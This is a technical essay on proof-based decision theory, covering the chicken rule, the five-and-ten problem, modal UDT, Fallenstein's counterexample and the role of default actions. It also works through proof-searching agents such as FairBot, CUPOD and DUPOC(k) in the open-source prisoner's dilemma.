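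In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with the chicken rule takes the $10, so it doesn't take the $5 in the ordinary numbers. PA doesn't prove that it won't take the $5, though, so the agent does take it in some other model of PA. The correct payoffs of 5 and 10 are still provable in that model, so the agent can't have taken the $5 by comparing them. It took the $5 because the model contains a nonstandard proof that it wouldn't. The agent's estimate of what the $5 is worth therefore depends only on models in which it defies a proof.

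This is harmless in the five-and-ten problem, because the $5 is worth 5 in those models too, but it does harm when the payoff depends on whether such a proof exists.

### Fallenstein's counterexample

In Fallenstein's example there are two actions and three outcomes, here given as payoffs of 10, 5 and 0:

- Action 2 always yields 5.
- Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. In that case it yields 0.

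Writing a₁ for "the agent takes action 1", the payoff is 10 if a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁, and 0 if a₁ ∧ □¬a₁.

If an agent takes action 1, PA doesn't prove that it won't, because PA is sound. So every agent that takes action 1 gets 10. The simplest such agent returns 1 without any reasoning. It gets 10 if and only if PA is consistent, which it is.

Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5. The proof uses the sentence X, "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't". Steps 1 to 4 show that if X is provable, X is true.

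1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent takes action 1. By X, taking action 1 triggers the clause that yields 0, so "action 1 leads to 0" is provable.
2. "Action 2 leads to 5" is provable from the universe's code, so the loop stops there at the latest. Since the agent took action 1, the loop must have stopped on a proof that action 1 leads to 10 or to 5.
3. Action 1 can't lead to 0 and also to 10 or 5. Together, the two proofs show that the agent doesn't take action 1.
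4. So if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't. This is X.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and therefore also proves "action 1 leads to 0".
6. If the agent did take action 1, then by X, PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so the agent takes action 2.

This proof works whichever action the loop checks first, and it still works if the agent has the explicit chicken rule. An agent with the rule takes action 1 either because it found a proof that it wouldn't, in which case X holds immediately, or because it proved a payoff of at least 5 for action 1, in which case step 3 applies.

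### Do stronger axioms help?

Fallenstein first claims that modal UDT also fails here if it searches in a stronger system than PA, but later says that the proof only works for the version that searches in PA. The later statement describes the proof correctly, because step 3 gives a disproof of action 1 in the agent's own system, while the universe depends on whether PA disproves action 1. These conditions are the same only if the agent searches in PA.

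Whether the failure persists depends on the order in which the loop checks the actions. The following calculation is not Fallenstein's. Suppose the universe is unchanged, the agent searches in PA+1, and it checks action 1 first.

1. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 1. PA+1 would then prove "action 1 leads to 10", since every claim about a rejected action is provable. This is the loop's first question, so the agent would take action 1.
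2. PA can verify step 1, so it would also prove that the agent takes action 1, and PA would be inconsistent.
3. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. It therefore proves that PA has no proof that the agent rejects action 1, and so that action 1 leads to 10.
4. The loop's first question succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

If the agent checks action 2 first, step 1 fails, because the loop might stop at action 2 before it asks about action 1, but Fallenstein's proof can be repaired. Suppose again that X is provable and that the agent takes action 1. The loop must have stopped on a proof in PA+1 that action 1 leads to 10. Together with X, this shows in PA+1 that the agent doesn't take action 1, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, the agent doesn't take action 1. PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 2, because the oracle then answers "yes" to its first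 question. In both cases the agent doesn't take action 1, so PA proves this without assuming its own consistency, and X follows. The agent takes action 2.

| Agent | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Modal UDT in PA, either order | 2 | 5 |
| Modal UDT in PA+1, checks action 1 first | 1 | 10 |
| Modal UDT in PA+1, checks action 2 first | 2 | 5 |

The results for PA+1 also hold for PA+2, PA+3 and so on. Adding axioms therefore isn't enough by itself, and a designer who doesn't already know that action 1 is better has no reason to list it first. Fallenstein also notes that one can define an analogous universe for each stronger system. If the universe's outcome depends on whether PA+1 proves that the agent rejects action 1, the original proof applies to an agent that searches in PA+1, whichever action it lists first.

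### Is this a fair test?

The optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't cover this universe, because the problem isn't provably extensional: PA can't prove that the outcome depends only on the action. Fallenstein suspected this but hadn't tried to prove it. To prove it, compare an agent that always takes action 1 with one that takes action 1 if and only if PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, both take action 1, and the first gets 10. The second gets 10 only if PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, which doesn't follow from PA's consistency alone. So GL can't prove that the two agents get the same outcome. In fact the outcome does depend only on the action, because PA is sound, so both agents get 10.

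One could also reply that every agent fails on its own evil problem. Fallenstein answers that acting differently would have got the agent 10 instead of 5 here, but wouldn't have helped it on its evil problem.

*Third-person counterfactuals* counts an outcome as an action's outcome if PA proves that the action leads to it and doesn't prove that the agent rejects the action. This definition doesn't reveal the mistake. PA proves that action 2 leads to 5 and that action 1 leads to 0. It doesn't prove that the agent rejects action 2, because the agent takes that action. It also doesn't prove that the agent rejects action 1. If it did, the agent would have found a proof that action 1 leads to 10 and taken action 1. So each action has exactly one outcome, and by this definition the agent chose the better one.

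Fallenstein contrasts this counterexample with a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. The agent may choose badly there too, but PA proves no outcome for either action, so the agent clearly has no basis for choosing. In the counterexample, the agent has an outcome for every action, but one of them is wrong.

### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

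The order in which the chicken step checks actions is harmless for a single agent with a sound system, but it can matter when there are two agents. An objection from March 2013 describes a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that are identical except that one checks "cooperate" first and the other checks "defect" first. If PA were inconsistent, each would play chicken on the first action it checked, so one would cooperate and the other would defect. PA can prove this conditional. If PA also proved that the first agent's cooperation implies the second's, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So PA doesn't prove that implication, and neither agent finds the proof that would make cooperation attractive.

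In the discussion, one reader suggested that the agents instead go through all of PA's theorems and defy the first one that rules out any action. Another replied that this works only if PA can prove that the two agents would find matching theorems first. They added that, more generally, there is always a model of PA in which everything is "provable", and PA can't prove anything that is false in that model. What an agent would do if its axioms were inconsistent therefore limits what PA can prove about it, even though the axioms are consistent. The same fact explains the two results for PA+1 above.

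The difficulty disappears if both agents check their actions in the same order. Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* showed that, in this case, if one agent plays chicken on the first or second action, so does the other, and that S can prove this.

### Is it reasonable to sabotage one's own self-knowledge?

Benson-Tilsen doesn't consider the rule wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. However, the agent gives up fairly little. PA can't prove which action the agent takes, but it still proves what each action leads to, which is all the agent needs to choose. Vladimir_Nesov makes this point about the prisoner's dilemma, where "I cooperate" has to stay unprovable while "if I cooperate, so does the other player" can remain provable. Benson-Tilsen's corollary about highest-first search suggests that some loss of self-knowledge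 like this may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, although the corollary's exceptions weaken that suggestion.

A related objection concerns evidence that doesn't come from the agent's source code. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, a forum post, describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose just before it decides, and never at any other time. Someone with its brain scans could show that it will take the $5. A reader commenting on Slepnev's post raised a similar case, in which the agent watches a copy of itself act in exactly the same situation.

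If the agent adds such evidence to its axioms, it can prove that it takes the $5 and therefore doesn't take the $10. The rule then makes it take the $10, so at least one of the axioms was false. Either the picture doesn't reliably precede the choice or the copy's situation wasn't the same. So these stories can't be true as told if the agent follows the rule and has the evidence itself. If only the observer has the evidence, the agent has no proof to defy, and the observer can predict its action without affecting it, just as PA+2 can predict a PA-based agent.

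### Would the agent keep the rule?

Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the rule, but leaves the question open. The five-and-ten problem gives some reason for concern. Suppose that before the choice, the agent can keep the rule or remove it, and that its later search tries payoffs from 0 upwards, with ties going to the $5. PA proves that without the rule, the later agent takes the $5. With the rule, it takes the $10, but PA can't prove this, because a proof would also show that the agent rejects the $5, and the agent would then take the $5. So an agent that searches in PA and acts only on payoffs it can prove could not take the rule's benefit into account when deciding whether to keep it. With highest-first search, deleting the rule would not lower the payoff.

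### Can probabilities replace the rule?

One alternative is to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed this as a device for proofs, so the agent need not actually be random. Slepnev replied that it works in Newcomb's problem only if the same random replacement affects every copy of the agent.

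His objection is easy to check. Suppose the agent provably takes both boxes, except that each of the two calls to A() has an independent 1% chance of returning a random action. If the call that makes the choice returns 1, the predictor's call most likely still returned 2. The closed box has only a 0.5% chance of being full, so taking it alone is worth 5,000 on average, while taking both boxes is worth 6,000, and the agent keeps taking both. If the two calls share one random draw, taking the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000. But Slepnev considers it unrealistic to assume that separate players in a prisoner's dilemma share a random draw.

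Agents that assign probabilities to logical statements face a version of the original agent's problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, it has to condition on a statement with probability 0 to evaluate that action, and the result is undefined. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in Christiano and colleagues' framework for assigning coherent probabilities to logical sentences, this rule may only force the probability of such an action to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

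## When does the default action decide?

An agent takes its default action when its search finds nothing. The default also affects the choice indirectly, through the agent's code. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, the agent takes the $5 if its search succeeds and the $10 by default, so a Löbian argument can favour the $5 but not the $10.

### A payoff that PA cannot settle

Fallenstein's example of a problem that leaves an agent without guidance is a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise:

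```
U():
    if PA is consistent:
        return 10 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    otherwise:
        return 10 if A() = 2, otherwise 0
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 0. The first agent ignores its own code. For each action a, it imagines a program that always returns a in its place, and asks the oracle, for each payoff, whether PA proves that U() would return that payoff. PA can't prove that the program returning 1 gets 10, because that would require PA to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA also can't prove that this program gets 0, because that would require it to prove its own inconsistency, which a sound system cannot do. The same goes for the program that returns 2. The oracle therefore answers "no" to all four questions, and the agent takes its default action.

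The agent gets 10 if its default is action 1 and 0 if its default is action 2. Neither default is better in general, because a universe with the two rewards swapped would reverse the results.

If the agent searches in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, it proves that the program returning 1 gets 10, so it takes action 1 whatever its default is. This fits the optimality theorem for modal UDT. But if the universe tested the consistency of PA+1 instead, an agent searching in PA+1 would again find nothing and would take its default action.

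### Modal UDT doesn't reach its default here

Fallenstein overlooks what modal UDT can prove from its own code when saying that the agent can't prove an outcome for either action in this universe and therefore takes its default. The following calculation is not Fallenstein's.

If PA were inconsistent, the oracle would answer "yes" to modal UDT's first question, and the agent would take the action it lists first. PA can verify this, so PA proves that if the agent takes the action it lists second, then PA is consistent.

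Suppose the agent lists action 2 first. If it takes action 1, PA is consistent, so U() returns 10. PA therefore proves "action 1 leads to 10". PA doesn't prove "action 2 leads to 10", because if it did, the agent would take action 2 and get 0. So the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

Now suppose it lists action 1 first:

1. If the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent, so U() returns 0. PA therefore proves "action 2 leads to 0". This is the last of the loop's four questions.
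2. The first question is whether action 1 leads to 10. If PA proved this, the agent would take action 1, and PA could verify that it does. PA would then prove that U() returns 10, and so prove its own consistency.
3. The second question is whether action 2 leads to 10. If PA proved this, the agent would take action 2 and get 0.
4. The third question is whether action 1 leads to 0. If PA proved this, the agent would take action 1 and get 10.
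5. PA is sound, so the first three answers are "no". The agent reaches the fourth question, takes action 2 and gets 0.

The agent takes an action that provably yields the worst payoff because it has no proof about the other action. It would have done better with no proof at all and action 1 as its default. A programmer might well omit the round for payoff 0, since there is no benefit in proving that an action leads to the worst outcome. The first two searches would still find no proof, and the default would then decide.

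| Agent | Default is action 1 | Default is action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own code, PA | 10 | 0 |
| Ignores its own code, PA+1 | 10 | 10 |
| Modal UDT in PA, lists action 2 first | 10 | 10 |
| Modal UDT in PA, lists action 1 first | 0 | 0 |
| The same, without the round for 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Modal UDT in PA+1, either order | 10 | 10 |

For modal UDT, the default matters only when the search fails. Suppose the oracle answers "yes" to one of the agent's questions. PA then proves the corresponding sentence, and also proves that it is provable. So PA proves that the search stops at or before that question and never reaches the default. Changing the default then doesn't change what PA can prove about the agent's action, at least in problems that can be written in GL. Whether the search fails therefore doesn't depend on which action is the default.

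### Swapping the roles of the two notes

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 if it finds a proof in favour of the $5, and otherwise takes the $10. As Demski and Garrabrant admit, only these roles broke the symmetry between the notes. The mirror agent has them the other way round:

```
A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A()=5 implies U()=x) and (A()=10 implies U()=y)"
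        with x and y taken from 0, 5, 10
    if a proof turns up with y > x, return 10
    otherwise return 5
```

This agent takes the $10 without needing a Löbian argument. It finds a short proof from the code of U() with x=5 and y=10, and returns 10 because y is larger. The original agent can find the same proof, but its code does nothing with it.

The Löbian derivation for the original agent uses only the line that returns 5 when the search finds a proof, not the default line. The default still matters because it is the only way the agent can take the $10, so no proof the agent finds can lead to that choice. For PA to prove that the original agent takes the $10, it would have to prove that the search fails.

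The length of the search still matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest comparison takes 300 symbols in one universe and 60,000 in another, where the branch of U() for taking the $10 contains a long computation. Suppose also that the spurious proof in favour of the $5 takes fewer than 5,000 symbols in both universes, since it can skip that branch.

| Branch for the $10 | Longest proof searched | Default $10 (original) | Default $5 (mirror) |
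|---|---|---|---|
| short | 100 symbols | $10, by default | $5, by default |
| short | 10,000 symbols | $5, spurious proof | $10, honest proof |
| long | 10,000 symbols | $5, spurious proof | $5, by default |
| long | 100,000 symbols | $5, spurious proof | $10, honest proof |

In the third row, both agents take the $5, but for different reasons. A spurious proof can't lead the mirror agent to take the $10, because any proof it acts on must give the true payoff of the note it takes.

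With a long enough search, each agent takes the note that is not its default. This holds for any agent of this form with two actions, as long as the other action's payoff is not the lowest on the list. An honest proof moves the agent away from a worse default, and a spurious proof moves it away from a better one. The mirror agent does well only because its designer made the worse note the default. A designer would normally choose the best action they know of as the default, as in Fallenstein's meliorizers.

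The default also affects what other programs can prove about an agent. Suppose an agent with a provability oracle takes the $5 if its search succeeds and the $10 if it fails. If PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed and the agent would take the $5. PA can verify this, so it proves that if the agent takes the $10, PA is consistent. A consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the agent takes the $10, even when the agent does.

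The mirror agent, given an oracle, provably takes the $10. A universe that pays a bonus if PA proves that the agent takes the $10 would pay the mirror agent but not an agent that takes the $10 by default. The same difference can affect games between agents that read each other's code. The difference disappears for a program with a finite search, because PA can prove that the program takes its default action by tracing the failed search step by step. But that proof is longer than any the program checks, so a predictor with a similar length limit could miss it.

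### Stopping with an error

A fixed default action can hide the agent's failure to prove anything useful. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has no default. If any action lacks a provable payoff, the agent is instructed to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Slepnev claims only that the agent returns the action its formal system proves to be optimal, if there is one.

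Stopping with an error makes a failure easy to see, but the universe program U() calls the agent A() and can't continue without a value, so U() would return no payoff either. In the program version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's own call to A() would already fail.

Slepnev's agent also breaks down more often than necessary. Suppose action 1 provably yields 10, the highest possible payoff, and the payoff of action 2 depends on a sentence that PA can't settle even assuming the agent takes action 2. Modal UDT takes action 1, which action 2 can't beat, but Slepnev's agent breaks down because it can't prove what action 2 yields.

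### Counting an unknown payoff as zero

A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a more forgiving version. For any action without a provable positive payoff, the agent adds the axiom "A()=a implies U()=0" to its system while it decides, and then takes the action with the highest payoff. The commenter chose 0, reasoning that no value is privileged, so the unknown payoffs average out to 0.

As written, the proposal also adds the axiom for an action that provably yields, say, −5. The axiom and the proven payoff together imply that the agent doesn't take that action, which makes every payoff for it provable. Limiting the axiom to actions with no provable payoff avoids this, but two difficulties remain.

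The agent counts an action as 0 if it can't prove the action's payoff, but 0 is not a neutral value. Suppose action 1 provably yields 3, and action 2 yields either −10 or 10, but PA can't prove which. The agent takes action 1. Subtracting 5 from every payoff shouldn't affect a rational choice, but action 1 then yields −2, action 2 still counts as 0, and the agent takes action 2.

The rule also doesn't always remove the need for a default. In the consistency problem, the agent that ignores its own code has no provable payoff for either action, so both count as 0. The action that wins ties is then in effect the default. If that is action 1, the agent gets 10, and the axiom it relied on, that action 1 yields 0, is false. The agent's soundness no longer guarantees that its claim about the action it takes is true.

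Slepnev agreed that such a variation would work but was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a universe where some actions have no provable payoff. Such universes often arise from games whose players are in different positions, and he didn't want to suggest he had a good solution for them.

### Searching again with stronger axioms

Another response to a failed search is to try again in a stronger system. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* defines "escalating" modal UDT, which runs the usual loop but uses PA+n for its nth search. Unlike in ordinary modal UDT, later searches can assume that the systems used in earlier ones are consistent, which should help them prove that the earlier searches failed.

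This solves the difficulty in the consistency problem. If the agent lists action 1 first, its first search, in PA+1, finds a proof that action 1 leads to 10. If it lists action 2 first, the first search fails, because the agent would otherwise take action 2 and get 0. The second search, in PA+2, finds the proof for action 1.

The agent still runs a finite number of searches, so it needs a default for when they all fail. With two actions and two outcomes, it uses no theory stronger than PA+4. If an agent that ignores its own code escalated in the same way, its default would still determine its action in a universe that tests the consistency of PA+10.

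### Can a stronger system foresee the agent's action?

If the agent never goes beyond PA+4, one might expect PA+100 to be able to predict it. LaVictoire conjectured something close to this for universes whose payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of which action PA+100 proves the agent will take. The conjecture has two parts:

- The predictor is correct, meaning that if the agent takes an action, PA+100 proves that it does.
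- The agent takes the action that pays best when the predictor is correct.

The post refutes each part with a universe that has two actions, α and β. The agent lists α first. In the universe that refutes the claim about the predictor, α pays 10 only if PA+100 wrongly predicts β:

```
U():
    if A() = β, return 5
    if PA+100 proves "A()=β", return 10
    otherwise return 0
```

The agent makes four searches:

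1. PA+1 doesn't prove that α leads to 10. If it did, the agent would take α, and U() would return 10 only if PA+100 proved that the agent takes β, which would be false.
2. PA+2 doesn't prove that β leads to 10, because the agent would take β and get 5.
3. PA+3 doesn't prove that α leads to 5, because α never pays 5.
4. PA+4 proves that β leads to 5 from the code of U(). The agent takes β.

Taking β is the right choice, since an agent that takes α gets 0. But PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes β, so the predictor fails to predict this choice. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including "A()=β". PA could verify this and prove that α leads to 10, so the agent's first search would succeed and it would take α. A proof in PA+100 that the agent takes β would therefore show that PA+100 is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

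Two more axioms would be enough in this universe, although the post doesn't say so. Only the first and third searches could lead the agent to take α, and PA+102 can rule out both:

- If the first search succeeded, the agent would take α, and PA could verify this. PA+1 would then prove that U() returns 10, and so that PA+100 proves β as well as α. That makes PA+100 inconsistent according to PA+1, and PA+101 would contradict itself. PA+102 includes the axiom that PA+101 is consistent.
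- If PA+3 proved that α leads to 5, it would also prove that the agent takes β, because α never pays 5. PA+100 would then prove this too, and PA could verify that it does. So PA would prove that α leads to 10, and the first search would already have succeeded, which PA+102 has ruled out.

The agent takes β whether or not the second search succeeds, so PA+102 proves that the agent takes β without having to prove whether that search fails. But if the predictor in the universe's code used PA+102 instead of PA+100, the same argument would show that PA+102 fails to predict the agent there.

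### When a constant agent does better

The other universe swaps the two payoffs for α:

```
U():
    if A() = β, return 5
    if PA+100 proves "A()=β", return 0
    otherwise return 10
```

An agent that always takes α gets 10, because PA+100 is sound and doesn't prove that it takes β. The escalating agent takes β and gets 5. Its second, third and fourth searches go as before. The first is the one that matters:

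1. Suppose PA+1 proves that α leads to 10. The agent then takes α, and PA can verify this.
2. So PA+1 proves that U() returns 10, and therefore that PA+100 doesn't prove "A()=β".
3. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA+1 has proved that PA+100 is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA+1 can't even prove its own consistency.

This time the predictor is correct. PA+100 proves that the systems the agent uses are consistent, which is enough to show that the first three searches fail and the agent takes β. If the agent took α and the predictor foresaw it, the payoff would be 10, so the agent doesn't take the best action given a correct predictor. That refutes the other part of the conjecture.

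This is the same universe as in Fallenstein's counterexample, with PA+100 in place of PA. Taking α yields 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent won't take it. The earlier calculation for PA+1 carries over, so an agent that searches in PA+101 from the start gets 10 if it lists α first and 5 if it lists β first. Escalating one step at a time doesn't help, because the fourth search finds an adequate proof for β and the agent never reaches PA+101.

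The post suggests that a predictor could always foresee what modal UDT does if it used PA plus every true sentence of the form "every number has property F" as an axiom, where a program can check F for each number. "This search never finds a proof" has that form, so for each search that fails, the predictor has its failure as an axiom. For each search that succeeds, PA can verify the proof. The predictor can then follow the agent's code to its action.

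No program could list these axioms, since that would solve the halting problem. They also wouldn't help the escalating agent get the 10 in the universe above. To prove that α leads to 10, PA+1 would have to prove that this predictor is consistent, which is even harder than proving that PA+100 is consistent.

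## Do search order and defaults decide games between agents that read each other's code?

When the universe contains a second proof-based agent, each agent's default affects what the other can prove. The standard test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that receive each other's source code before they choose. As in Soares and Fallenstein's example, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

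Before anyone used proofs, game theorists had a way to get programs to cooperate. A program can check whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, cooperate if it is, and defect otherwise. When two copies play each other, neither programmer could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. But Critch points out that the check is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

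### FairBot and its mirror

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces comparing code with searching for a proof. Its agent FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious from their code. Mutual cooperation fits the code because each could have a proof that the other cooperates, but mutual defection also seems to fit, because then neither has a proof. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection. Let A stand for "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B for "FairBot 2 cooperates".

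1. From the code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A and it proves B, so by the first line both agents cooperate.
3. PA can carry out step 2, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both agents find their proofs and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the result. The argument doesn't depend on the two programs being the same, so the FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even search in different proof systems, as long as both prove everything that some suitable common system proves.

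*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", which reverses FairBot's rule and cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. Two CUPODs defect against each other, by the proof above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects" throughout. So two FairBots, which defect by default, get 2 each, while two CUPODs, which cooperate by default, get 1 each.

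Löb's theorem favours the action that needs a proof over the default, as in the five-and-ten problem. Barasz and colleagues say in a footnote that this "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

### Searches that have to stop

Critch and colleagues study versions that search only proofs of up to k characters. Their DUPOC(k), "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is a bounded FairBot, and CUPOD(k) is the same agent with cooperation and defection swapped. They prove that for large k, two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate and two copies of CUPOD(k) defect.

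The paper's main tool is a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k above some threshold, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. Suppose also that f is an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds some positive constant times the logarithm of k. Then the system proves p[k] for every k above another threshold. For the two self-play results, f(k) = k. The paper also assumes that the system can expand and check a proof in time proportional to the proof's length.

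As in the five-and-ten problem, the proof's length grows more slowly than the limit, so the proof eventually fits. The theorem doesn't give the limit at which this happens. Below that threshold, an agent can still take its default action, as an easier case in the paper shows. CUPOD(10) cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of that defection fits into 10 characters, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

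Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what DUPOC(k) does when it plays against itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect by default. They usually reasoned that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. The self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress.

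The order in which these agents enumerate proofs affects only their running time. FairBot looks for a proof of a single sentence, so its action depends only on whether one exists within the limit. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a tiny fraction of a second. Proof order mattered in the five-and-ten problem because the agent could act on proofs of several different sentences.

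### FairBot against CUPOD

When FairBot meets CUPOD, with both searching in PA without a length limit, each takes its default:

1. CUPOD cooperates only if PA has no proof that FairBot defects. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that CUPOD cooperates would show that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem there is no such proof, and FairBot defects.
2. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that CUPOD cooperates. A proof that FairBot defects would therefore also show that PA is consistent. CUPOD finds no such proof and cooperates.

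So FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. We can confirm this with provability logic. Let f stand for "FairBot cooperates" and m for "CUPOD cooperates". The code gives f ↔ □m and m ↔ ¬□¬f, and the solution is f ↔ □⊥ and m ↔ ¬□⊥. PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, and both equations hold when we substitute the solution. Barasz and colleagues show that the solution describes what the agents do.

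FairBot recognises cooperation that comes from a successful search, because PA can verify that a proof exists. It can't recognise cooperation by default, because that would mean proving that a search fails. An extra axiom changes this. The following results come from solving the same equations with PA+1 in place of PA for one or both agents:

| FairBot searches in | CUPOD searches in | FairBot | CUPOD | Payoffs |
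|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | defects | cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| PA | PA+1 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| PA+1 | PA | cooperates | cooperates | 2 and 2 |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | defects | cooperates | 3 and 0 |

In the second row, CUPOD can prove that FairBot's search fails, so it defects and avoids being exploited. In the third row, FairBot can prove that CUPOD's search fails, so it cooperates. With the stronger axioms, FairBot gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got by finding no proof.

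### The mixed pair with bounded searches

If a finite search fails, a proof can show this by tracing its steps, so the outcome depends on whether that proof, or any other, fits within k characters. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k, DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates, and listed this among their open problems.

They also explained why the obvious proof, which relies on symmetry, doesn't work. The two programs look like mirror images, but swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. If the symmetry were exact, one program would cooperate and the other would defect, and DUPOC(k) would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

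Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settle the question for a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their system is PA with two extra constants, one for each action. An added axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which, and the system also contains the version of this axiom with the constants swapped. The proof then runs as follows:

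1. Swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping C and D throughout the code of DUPOC(k) gives CUPOD(k), and the reverse. So the sentence DUPOC(k) looks for, "CUPOD(k) cooperates", turns into the sentence CUPOD(k) looks for, "DUPOC(k) defects".
3. Both searches therefore succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC(k) would cooperate and CUPOD(k) would defect. DUPOC(k) would then have proved something false, which soundness rules out.
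5. Both searches fail, so DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It holds for every k, whereas the self-play results need k to be large. But it depends on a system built to make step 1 work. In a system that wrote C as 0 and D as 1, and where statements about 1 took one more symbol than statements about 0, a proof and its swapped version could have different lengths, so only one might fit the limit.

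The argument also requires both programs to have the same limit. Suppose CUPOD's limit were large enough to hold a complete trace of DUPOC(k)'s search. If that search failed, CUPOD would find the trace, which proves that DUPOC(k) defects, and would defect too. This is the bounded counterpart of the second row in the table above.

### A spurious proof in the prisoner's dilemma

FairBot and CUPOD search for proofs of unconditional claims about the opponent, while other agents defined by Critch and colleagues search for proofs of conditional ones. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. For large k, two copies of CIMCIC cooperate and two copies of DIMCID defect, so each pair again does the opposite of its default.

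Critch and colleagues state in a footnote that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues report that Löb's theorem refutes this. The reasoning resembles the five-and-ten problem:

1. Suppose PA proves that DIMCID defects against this opponent.
2. Then PA also proves "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", because the premise is provably false.
3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects.
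4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that DIMCID defects, and so it does.

DIMCID acts on a spurious claim about an action it doesn't take. Here the mistake helps DIMCID, which gets 3 instead of 2. CIMCIC, like modal UDT, can't make this mistake because its claim is about the action it takes.

### When trying the best outcome first backfires

Trying outcomes from best to worst protects a single agent against spurious proofs, but it can prevent two agents from reaching an agreement. An early forum post, *AI cooperation in practice*, describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that both players will do the same thing, and otherwise defects. The post generalises this to other games, but a later edit calls the generalisation "not obviously possible".

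The difficulty arises for an agent that runs two searches and defects if both fail. In the exploitation search, the agent looks for a proof that it defects while the opponent cooperates, which would give it a payoff of 3, and defects if it finds one. In the agreement search, it looks for a proof that both cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Suppose the agent runs the exploitation search first, looks for proofs in PA in both searches, and plays against a copy of itself.

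1. Two copies receive the same input and do the same thing, so PA proves that one can't defect while the other cooperates. The exploitation search could succeed only if PA were inconsistent.
2. The agent cooperates only if the exploitation search fails. A proof that both copies cooperate would therefore show that PA is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem there is no such proof. The agreement search fails too, and both copies defect.

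If the agent runs the agreement search first, Löb's theorem applies as it does for FairBot, and the copies cooperate. But the agent then also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and misses the 3 it could have had. Running the agreement search second but in PA+1 gets the better result in both games, because PA+1 proves that the exploitation search between copies fails. The payoffs, again worked out from the agents' equations, are:

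| Agent | Against its copy | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement first, all in PA | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation first, all in PA | 1 | 3 |
| Exploitation first in PA, then agreement in PA+1 | 2 | 3 |

A weakness of the agent in the last row is that it and FairBot defect against each other. This happens because the agent's cooperation depends on a search failing, and FairBot can't prove in PA that the search fails.

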